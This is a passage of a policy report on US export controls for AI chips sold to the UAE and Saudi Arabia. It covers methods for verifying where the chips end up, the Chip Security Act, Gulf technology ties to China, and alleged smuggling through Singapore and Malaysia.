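Most of the critics would still allow some sales. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that "a hard bargain does not mean no bargain," and Moolenaar even began his letter by praising the UAE deal. The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, lists a complete ban on chips for the Gulf among Washington's options but says it may be unfeasible given American ties to the region.

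| Critic | Access they would allow | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Some American data centers built with local partners; enough chips for Emirati companies to train models a generation behind the best | No Gulf investment in Chinese AI or chips; local export control laws; access for American officials to verify use |
| Adamson | Sales under strict security terms, with better treatment possible later | Regular reports, staff vetting and customer checks |
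| Moolenaar, House Select Committee on the CCP | Large sales, within the 10 percent cap | No Chinese equipment, staff or remote users; training of the most advanced models stays in the United States |
| Jack Burnham, FDD | Exports to close allies and proven partners first | Strict physical and cyber security; consider suspending transfers to the UAE and revoking licenses |

Senators have mostly asked for specific safeguards. In July 2025, Warren and Republican Mike Rounds urged the administration to restore the parts of the Diffusion Rule that discouraged offshoring and misuse, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In March 2026, Warren and Republican Jim Banks asked for a pause and review of all licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on assurances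 from executives with "a financial stake in the outcome," according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

The critics and supporters are therefore closer on American-run data centers than they sound. They disagree mainly about the chips that G42 and Humain would control themselves and what Washington should demand in return. Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Moolenaar all wanted the UAE to stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. Just Security found no visible Emirati concession on China in exchange for the July rule. In an August letter, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked the Commerce Department which changes in the UAE's conduct toward China had justified the upgrade (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

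## The case for relying only on what can be checked

Supporters and critics of the Gulf sales both focus on what Emirati and Saudi leaders intend, but a third group thinks Washington can largely set that question aside. If American officials can detect a breach and are ready to punish it, even a government that would like to help China has a good reason not to. Checks also help when a government wants to prevent breaches but is not very able to, because they can catch failures that its customs service misses.

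The CSIS researchers came close to this view in early 2025. They thought Washington could support the data centers that G42 was building for Microsoft but should "proceed with caution" on G42's much larger plans. They thought selling technology without ongoing oversight was no longer enough. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) turned this idea into terms for a deal in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*. A buyer would report regularly on where its chips were and how it protected them, ask Washington before passing them on, and cooperate with American investigations. They advised against any deal in which the partner would not reliably supply that information. Winter-Levy also helped write the CSIS paper and some of the strongest criticism of the Gulf sales, so this position overlaps considerably with the critics' "hard bargain."

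The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect the diversion of every advanced chip sold abroad. Its lead sponsors in the House are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat. Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to FDD.

### Ten methods

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that BIS could put in place within about a year and rates how reliably each would catch state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms, and smuggling brokers. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. The table combines some similar methods.

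| Method | What it observes | Who would run it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Whether the paperwork matches from seller to data center | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low |
| On-site inspection | Servers and serial numbers on the day of the visit | Auditor or BIS | High |
| Video inspection, by fixed camera or guided tour | The same, through a camera | Auditor or BIS | Medium |
| Random return request | Whether the owner can quickly hand over a particular chip | Auditor or BIS | High |
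| Delay-based location check | How far a running chip is from a known server | Chipmaker, with exporters or users, at BIS's request | High |
| Customer screening, and audits of the screening | Who owns and controls the buyer | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Comparison of declared use with the customer's business | Whether the customer's story is plausible | Auditor | Low |
| Audit of rented computing | How much computing each customer used | Cloud provider, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Medium |

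The auditors would be private firms accredited by BIS, which does not yet have an accreditation system. None of the ten methods would detect someone copying model weights or an engineer taking his knowledge to a Chinese competitor.

### Shipping records and serial numbers

An auditor checks shipping records by picking some chips at random and following their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data center. The auditor confirms that the license covers the buyer, quantity and destination, then compares it with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

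A smuggler can forge these documents. The sales chain is also long. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which may sell to a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. An American seller is generally not responsible for what a reseller does later unless the seller knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect document checks to work mainly on direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

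The other methods still depend on good records, because an inspector has to know which chips should be in a building. BIS's license and export records show what a buyer has received over time, but not what it has now. BIS requires data centers in its validated end user program to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Requiring every large buyer to keep them would be a cheap improvement.

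### What an inspection can find

Before an inspection, the data center sends a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then compare a random sample with the list and check that the machines work.

That last step matters because inspectors who only read stickers could miss a fraud like the one alleged in the Super Micro smuggling case. Prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

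Random sampling is powerful when inspectors can recognize a gap. Suppose a data center should have 1,000 racks, the operator has secretly removed 20, and inspectors choose 100 at random. That leaves 900 racks that nobody inspects. The first missing rack has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among them. If it is, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on for all 20:

Chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981) ≈ 1 − 0.12 = 88 percent

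The result depends on several conditions:

- If the operator replaced the racks with dummies that fool inspectors half the time, the chance falls to about 64 percent.
- If the operator removed only two racks, it falls to 19 percent. Two of Nvidia's standard racks hold 144 AI processors. Four visits a year, each with a new random sample, would raise the chance of finding that smaller theft to 57 percent.
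- If the operator chooses which racks to show, the chance could be zero.

Now suppose that all 1,000 racks are in place, but a Chinese company has rented 500 of them through a shell company. Even if inspectors opened every rack, they would find nothing missing. The inspection that had an 88 percent chance of catching the theft would not show who is using the machines.

### Video and random returns

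Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake. An operator could use AI to generate a false live feed of a compliant data center. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras could also film each other, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on another.

In a random return request, BIS would name a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection, which would be difficult if the chip were already in China. Data centers replace failed chips anyway. One study of 1,056 Nvidia processors found that about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year.

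This seems a good way to catch brokers in Southeast Asia, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. But BIS would need a central registry of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a forgery. The replacement figures also come from older A100s and H100s, and the owner of a GB300 would probably have to return the whole multi-chip unit.

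### Locating a chip by its response time

A delay-based location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds at most 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance. China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a chip in China could not answer a server in Abu Dhabi over fiber in less than 20 milliseconds.

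A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. To avoid accusing honest owners, the verifier has to accept some slow replies. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate that each extra millisecond of delay the verifier accepts lets a smuggler hide the chip another 100 kilometers away. A smuggler who controlled the server at the known location could also falsify the measurement.

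The check works only when a chip is installed and online, so it cannot track a shipment that a broker diverts on the way. But if BIS had a registry of every exported chip, it would have reason to investigate any chip that never came online.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That tool is voluntary, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that operators can remove such software.

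### Screening customers and measuring their use

Exporters screen customers before a sale. They collect the buyer's legal name, owners, directors, addresses and planned use of the chips, then compare them with the Entity List and other government lists. Commercial software can search corporate records for hidden links to China, but it can miss an owner if its data is incomplete or out of date. A buyer that passes can also change owners soon afterward.

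An auditor can check that the exporter did this work and did not deliberately avoid learning who its customer was. The exporter still has to report which customers need screening, so a dishonest exporter could leave some out. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing those reports with shipping records.

Auditing rented computing comes closest to showing who is using the chips. A cloud company would calculate how many operations each customer ran by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for 90 days and used 40 percent of their top speed would have run about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The auditor would then compare these totals with bills and, if possible, electricity use.

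A customer could avoid attention by renting from four cloud companies, each of which would see only a quarter of the total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. The totals also don't show who is behind a shell company or what the computing was for, so these audits would work best with customer screening.

### An American operator

An American operator sees customer accounts and usage records directly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favored joint ventures with American companies, or their subsidiaries, for the largest shipments. They reasoned that Washington should worry less about diversion if an American company is "ultimately on the hook."

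They also warned that American companies have limited visibility into how customers use their chips. An operator can record that a customer rented 500 racks without knowing what model the customer trained. American ownership doesn't guarantee honesty either, since Super Micro is an American company too. An American operator is probably the best single safeguard for a large Gulf campus, but someone still has to audit the operator.

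### G42's own monitoring system

In February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" an assurance compute framework, the monitoring system that Helberg praised in Congress. G42 says the system will continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It will also use cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does, down to individual tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes.

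The chips will sit inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which screens staff, restricts access, logs activity and separates regulated equipment from the rest. G42 says it developed the environment with guidance from both governments, using NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. According to CSIS, G42 had adopted more than 100 of those controls by late 2024, and Pentagon contractors reportedly tested its Microsoft-operated data centers for weaknesses that China could exploit. The CSIS researchers cautioned that the value of such controls depended on technical details.

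If the system works as G42 describes, it would cover both the location and the use of the chips, which no inspection can do. But G42 would run it, so the company could leave out a cluster, change a customer's name or send American officials an incomplete log. Helberg called the system a "voluntary" pilot (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*), so G42 could presumably also withdraw.

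The system would probably let American officials see who rented the chips and for how long, but not what the customers used them for. G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that Core42's software encrypts data so that a foreign government with legal power over a cloud company could obtain the data but not read it. This encryption, which G42 sells to its customers, fits poorly with Helberg's statement that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency."

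Outside checks would make the system much more credible. An auditor could compare G42's logs with its bills and electricity use, and Nvidia could separately verify where the chips were. In its announcement, G42 promises "auditability" but names no independent auditor.

### What BIS can afford to check

BIS's budget was about $171 million when the Commerce Department asked Congress to raise it to $303 million for fiscal 2026, according to the American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*. In 2025, BIS laid off staff and had its budget cut by $20 million. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not give BIS enough resources and describe its technology as outdated.

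By CSIS's cost estimate, the chips in a 100-megawatt data center are worth $2 billion to $2.4 billion, more than four times BIS's 2027 budget request. The agency also has to police exports of many other goods.

Inspections take a lot of work. The 100 racks in the example would hold 7,200 AI processors, and an inspector who spent a minute on each would need 120 hours. Inspectors could check a few processors in each rack instead, but then an operator could more easily hide a partly empty rack. Avellar and Grunewald recommend continuous location checks, video when something looks wrong, and visits for the riskiest exports. Private auditors would reduce the burden on BIS, but they would have a reason to be lenient if data centers chose and paid them.

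### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters "need confidence" that the Chinese military will not get their chips.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sold abroad. Commerce could choose among several kinds, including location checks and on-site audits. By the same deadline, it would have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. That reporting duty may be the most useful part, because an owner could no longer ignore a chip that had stopped responding.

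Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill refers to "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. Rehman has no legal background, but the criticism is sound, since an operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. The original bill gave Commerce only 180 days. If Congress instead passes the one-year version in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until December 2027, eight months after G42's current approval lapses. More advanced mechanisms could take about four years.

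By early December, the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released a text of more than 4,000 pages that included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

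The text also included the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said the defense bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access. Neither chamber had passed this text by December 8.

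In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirement as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The working H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development project make it hard to believe that tracking is infeasible. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, objects instead that chip provisions in the defense bill would harm the American AI chip industry.

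### Whether checks are too costly or insulting

Partners have complained about compliance costs and about how Washington classifies them. A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that the company was losing customers to competitors with looser controls. An Emirati official objected that Washington had "grouped" the UAE, then in D:4, "with our crazy neighbors."

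The executive wanted Washington to standardize the requirements and apply them to companies around the world. The Chip Security Act would partly do this, because it covers exports to any foreign country. A location check that applies in both Canada and the UAE is less insulting than one that applies only in the Gulf. Helberg told Congress that worries about Beijing apply to a "vast majority of US partners," including Canada.

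Checks can also benefit an honest partner. A July draft of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that better detection could let more countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments." Emirati officials complained to the CSIS researchers that Washington kept changing its requirements and gave them no clear path to better treatment. A published list of checks, with more chips for partners that pass, would address that complaint better than a private promise would.

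### Whether checks depend on the host

Skeptics of the Gulf governments object that most checks work only with the host's permission. An inspector needs a visa and access to the site. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner. They also note that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on individual facilities, missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors at a declared data center could likewise miss chips that never reached it.

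Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reply that Washington can make cooperation a condition of further sales. Washington learns something useful when a partner refuses an inspection, even if the inspectors see nothing. But the partner could keep using the chips it already has, unmonitored, until they wear out, and AI chips last about three to five years. This is a good reason to deliver chips in stages and make each delivery depend on checks of the previous one.

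Some designs depend much less on the host. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio and a lock inside the chip's package. The chip would work only while it held a short-lived permission, which the verifier would renew after each successful location check, so cutting the radio link would stop the chip. In simulations, the system rejected every attempt to hide a chip 300 kilometers away. But nobody has built it, and every data center would need its own private 5G cell. Partners would also probably find it the hardest safeguard to accept, because it could let the US government switch off their data centers.

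Even perfect detection would not deter a partner that expected no punishment. In the earlier example of a disguised Chinese customer, the chance of detection is 50 percent when American officials can see usage records. If Washington would cut the partner off after only 5 percent of detections, as in the wartime case, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5, half of what the partner gains.

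## Whether the UAE and Saudi Arabia have cut their technology ties to China

Neither country as a whole has cut its technology ties to China. G42 and Microsoft both say that G42 has removed its Huawei equipment. G42 has also given up its Chinese investments, though another company that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees reportedly took them over. Saudi Arabia's Humain has promised not to buy from Huawei. But other companies and government bodies in both countries kept working with Chinese firms, and Saudi Arabia announced several new deals with them in 2026.

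The evidence varies a lot in quality. Announced contracts and public events document some of the ties. The only evidence for others is on-the-record statements by companies or officials, and the most serious allegations come from anonymous sources.

### G42 before its pledge

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure and that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to cut its ties to Chinese companies (Gordon 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). The newspaper's government sources were anonymous, but Talal Al Kaissi, now Core42's chief executive, confirmed the main point on the record for G42. He said the company was trying to work with Microsoft to leave behind a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware."

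G42 also worked openly with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on virus detection during the pandemic and on the UAE's national genome program from March 2023, according to The Washington Institute's *G42 and China*. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had dealt with Huawei before G42 existed. His earlier company, Pegasus, opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017, according to The Wire China.

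Most of what is known about the American warnings of 2023 comes from anonymous officials. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42's Chinese ties directly with Sheikh Tahnoon, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. The Wall Street Journal published a longer account in July 2026, which the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva summarized in *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told the sheikh in spring 2023 that the UAE had to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June, American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42's break with its Chinese partners, and he agreed to them. The US government had also discussed putting G42 on a Commerce Department blacklist.

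In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote that G42 maintained "active relationships with blacklisted entities," including Huawei and BGI, according to the news site SpaceWar. G42 denied links to the Chinese government or military. It said its strategy since 2022 had been "not to engage with Chinese companies," according to Cabral (2024), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the genome partnership of March 2023, or with the Chinese hardware G42 was still trying to replace that November. G42 seems to have broken with Chinese companies later than it claimed, and under American pressure.

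### The hardware

In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei because "we cannot work with both sides." He also gave a commercial reason, saying that his Chinese partners were "not leaders in this domain" (Confino, 2023, *'We cannot work with both sides'*).

There is fairly good evidence that G42 removed the equipment. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that their staff had visited G42's sites and seen workers remove and discard Huawei hardware. Microsoft had a stake in the outcome, but its staff were at least outside observers.

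The cost of the removal to G42 is much less clear. One of its representatives told CSIS that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, though another admitted that a lot of the equipment had already lost much of its value. The Wall Street Journal puts the Huawei equipment at only $150 million. The two figures may measure different things, since the larger one covers all Chinese suppliers and may use original prices. Supporters of the chip sales cite the $2 billion as proof of commitment, but the actual loss may have been a small fraction of that.

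The Journal also reported that the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42. For more than six months, he told Sheikh Tahnoon what the company had to change. When American intelligence found something that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon informally told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

If this account is right, G42 did not fully keep its promises at first, but it corrected its lapses when Washington noticed them. That supports the argument for relying on checks. But each warning also showed G42 what American intelligence could detect, so when a problem disappeared after a warning, G42 may have fixed it or may have hidden it better.

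### The investments

G42 says it gave up its Chinese investments. A senior representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the company had "willingly" sold passive stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in two Chinese hardware companies, xFusion and Honor. In February 2024, G42's investment arm told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China."

But according to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the China-focused fund that Lunate took over five months later still held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) adds that it was unclear exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets.

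G42 may have technically kept its promise by transferring the assets to a related company. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee call the transfer an attempt to "obfuscate its ties to Beijing," which assumes more about G42's motives than the public evidence shows. CSIS more neutrally described the transfer as "more of a reorganization than true divestment."

When Washington asked G42 to leave China, the Emirati leadership apparently found a way to keep the investments. The stakes were passive, so the transfer is mainly evidence of what the leadership wants.

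### What Microsoft and G42 agreed

When Microsoft (2024) announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42, it said that a "first-of-its-kind binding agreement" gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between the two companies, which made it after consulting both governments, according to CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42*. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft, not Washington, would apparently be responsible for enforcing it.

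The companies have described most of the terms only vaguely, as "world-class best practices" and compliance with American and international law. According to CSIS, Semafor reported that G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

These terms are useful, but they seem to cover only technology that comes through Microsoft. They may not apply to the chips that G42 has been able to buy for itself without a license since July 2026.

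American officials disagreed about Microsoft's investment in G42. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, publicly called it a "positive development" in June 2024 because it pushed out Huawei (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Bloomberg reported that some people at the Pentagon doubted G42 would ever fully cut ties with China. Both views could be right, since G42 can replace a Chinese supplier and still keep other ties to China.

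### The missile-technology report

The most serious allegation against G42 dates from before its pledge. Sevastopulo (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* that American spy agencies obtained intelligence in 2022 indicating that G42 had transferred technology China used to extend the range of its fighter jets' air-to-air missiles.

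All of the sources were anonymous, and some details had fewer sources than the main claim:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| G42's technology helped upgrade long-range Chinese missiles | Six people familiar with the intelligence |
| The technology went to Huawei | Two of those six |
| The missiles were the PL-15 and PL-17 | One of the two who named Huawei, and one other person |
| The technology involved software to optimize the missiles' flight | Two people |
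| The UAE was moving closer to China more generally | Another six people |

The six people familiar with the intelligence may all have read the same few reports, so they cannot be treated as six independent sources. The intelligence concerned many American officials, but a few were more cautious. Officials also disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military. The Financial Times could not establish exactly what the technology was, and it found no evidence that transferring it would have broken any law.

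G42 rejected what it called "false and defamatory allegations" from sources whose motives it questioned. It also said the idea that it might have leaked technology to Huawei, then its supplier, was "factually baseless." Huawei called the claim "entirely untrue." William Burns, who ran the CIA at the time, declined to comment.

The article doesn't say where the technology came from, though the Senate Banking Democrats cite it as evidence that G42 provided "U.S. technology." G42 had expanded into aeronautics, satellites and mapping, so it could have developed flight software itself or bought it from a country other than the United States. A non-American origin might explain why the newspaper found no sign of a legal breach.

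G42's contribution may also have been modest. According to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025), a former senior CIA expert said that China had spent the 2010s building missiles, including these two, that already outranged their American equivalents. G42 was founded only in 2018, so if it helped at all, it probably helped to improve existing missiles.

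If the intelligence is correct, G42 gave a Chinese company technology with military uses, either knowing what it was for or without checking carefully enough. This still matters because Sheikh Tahnoon remains G42's chairman and Peng Xiao its chief executive.

But the allegation isn't evidence of how G42 has behaved since December 2023. When the intelligence arrived in 2022, Washington had not yet made its demands, and G42 had made no known promise to avoid Huawei, which was then an ordinary supplier. G42 also had much less to lose, with no Microsoft investment or prospect of a five-gigawatt campus. A similar transfer today would be much stronger evidence against G42, because the company would be breaking a promise and risking its supply of chips.

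### What remains in the UAE

Outside G42, the UAE has kept many of its Chinese ties, though some of the public evidence is several years old.

| Tie | Latest public evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's work for the telecom company e& | 5G contract in 2019; new agreement in February 2024 | Documented |
| Tencent's cloud, which runs Abu Dhabi's government services platform | 2025 | Documented |
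| G42's former Chinese investments, managed by Lunate | July 2024 | Anonymous sources |
| Genome research by G42 and BGI | March 2023, before G42's pledge | Documented |
| Joint air force exercise in Xinjiang | July 2024 | Documented |
| Chinese military personnel at an Abu Dhabi base | Around 2020 | Two anonymous former officials |
| Chinese port project with suspected military uses | Around 2022 | Leaked American documents |

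The telecom tie very likely lasted into 2026, because operators keep network equipment for years. The Washington Institute counts at least four Emirati deals with Huawei after the 5G contract. The research tie is the least certain, since G42 may have ended its work with BGI when it dropped its other Chinese partners. War with Iran may have made the UAE more cautious about military cooperation with China, but there is little public evidence either way.

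The allegation about the base comes from Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*. Two former senior American officials said the United States had asked to enter part of Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi, and that the UAE had refused. American agencies then collected more intelligence and concluded that Chinese military personnel were there. Neither official would explain how the agencies reached that conclusion or what the personnel were doing, and it is unclear whether they are still there.

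If the account is true, the UAE has refused American officials access to a sensitive site before, which matters for any plan that relies on inspections. But a military base is much more sensitive than a commercial data center, and the UAE has a stronger reason to admit inspectors when its chip supply depends on doing so. Hosting Chinese forces long-term would also cross the red line that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi proposed in 2025.

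The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that China was building a military port near Abu Dhabi, and then that the UAE had stopped the project at the US government's request. Classified American documents that later leaked indicated that work had restarted within about a year. Such military ties to China also helped stall the sale of F-35 fighter jets to the UAE.

### Saudi Arabia's newer deals

Saudi Arabia's ties to China are better documented because the kingdom announces many of them. In June 2026, the technology arm of its state housing company signed agreements with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance in Shenzhen during the housing minister's official visit, according to Arab News' *Saudi NHC Innovation signs AI, smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance* (2026). In September, at a technology conference in Riyadh, Tencent announced an investment in the kingdom. At the same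 event, ByteDance's cloud business, BytePlus, announced a partnership with the Saudi telecom operator Mobily to build BytePlus's first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East, according to Warner (2026), in *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia*.

Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a large data platform in Riyadh, according to Lawfare. Saudi officials are open about their interest in Chinese technology. One praised a "great wave" of Chinese scientific innovation when Chinese state media asked him about it, Warner reported in *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

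BytePlus's partnership with Mobily deserves the most attention because it could put Chinese engineers and equipment close to the Saudi operator's systems. Exporters still need a license to supply Nvidia's best chips to either company. If Mobily later applied for American chips, BIS would need to know whether the operator could keep them separate from ByteDance's cloud.

In 2024, the venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, also joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI startup, according to Lawfare. The investment gives Aramco a financial interest in the success of Zhipu, which would benefit from more computing power. But it doesn't show that Zhipu received any American technology.

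Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but it gives up little by doing so, because Huawei makes too few chips to replace the Nvidia chips Humain wants. Humain is also becoming more dependent on American business. In October 2026 it expanded its Nvidia deal with a plan for 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

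The promise also covers only what Humain buys. It doesn't stop Humain from renting computing power to a Chinese customer, and it doesn't apply to Aramco, Mobily or the housing company.

It is hard to say which country has the more worrying ties. Saudi Arabia was signing more visible commercial deals with Chinese technology companies in 2026, but the serious military and intelligence allegations are about the UAE. One of the former officials who spoke to Middle East Eye thought the Saudis "might be a little better."

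### What one company's break proves

G42's break with Huawei shows that American pressure can change what an Emirati company buys. It is much weaker evidence about the Emirati state, which kept working with Huawei through e&.

The UAE's remaining technology ties to China don't necessarily break a promise. A senior Emirati official told CSIS researchers that decoupling from China had to happen "in that isolated part of our economy" that works with the United States on sensitive technology, but he did not offer to decouple the rest. CSIS points out that the United States itself trades heavily with China while restricting particular technologies. The UAE could reasonably use Huawei equipment in its phone networks and keep it out of its AI data centers.

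But this approach works only if the two parts of the economy are separate, and in the UAE they have overlapped through e&'s stake in the data center builder Khazna and Sheikh Tahnoon's oversight of both G42 and Lunate. Even if G42 becomes an American company, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised, Washington will gain no new authority over e& or Lunate.

Dropping Chinese suppliers and investments also does not stop a company from serving Chinese customers. Xiao acknowledged part of this problem in November 2023, when he said that once data or models reach a client, "you don't have that type of control anymore."

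The best evidence for G42's break with China came from outsiders with access to the company: Microsoft's staff and, reportedly, the CIA. G42 let them in because it wanted American chips. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI* reports that Sheikh Tahnoon also agreed to outside compliance checks. Publishing the results would make G42's claims much easier to believe. Washington could ask for similar access to Humain and any other Gulf company that wants a large shipment of chips, including details of the equipment, staff and customers it shares with companies that still work with China.

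## Whether chips sold through Singapore and Malaysia have reached China

Chips sold through Singapore and Malaysia have very probably reached China. American prosecutors have brought several cases in which AI chips allegedly went through Singapore or Malaysia to China. Most of the charges are unproven, but the evidence includes payment records, messages on seized phones and an email in which someone told a Malaysian official that a batch of servers had gone to a Chinese buyer. The number of chips involved and the two governments' share of the blame are much harder to establish.

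### How many chips

Smugglers hide their sales, so every total is an estimate. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. They don't give a method, a range or a breakdown by route.

Court cases give narrower figures but more detail on how the chips moved. In the largest, the Super Micro case, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks. In a Florida case, the Justice Department alleges that Janford Realtor, which never sold real estate, exported chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Its first two shipments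 contained 400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100.

Most of the figures are in dollars, but one order in the Earthmade case allows a rough conversion. The order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, then:

- 27 servers × 8 chips = 216 chips
- $7.6 million ÷ 216 ≈ $35,000 per chip

| Source of the figure | Period | Value | Chips at $35,000 each | Route |
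|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by Rajaraman and colleagues | Three months to July 2025 | $1 billion | 29,000 | Not given |
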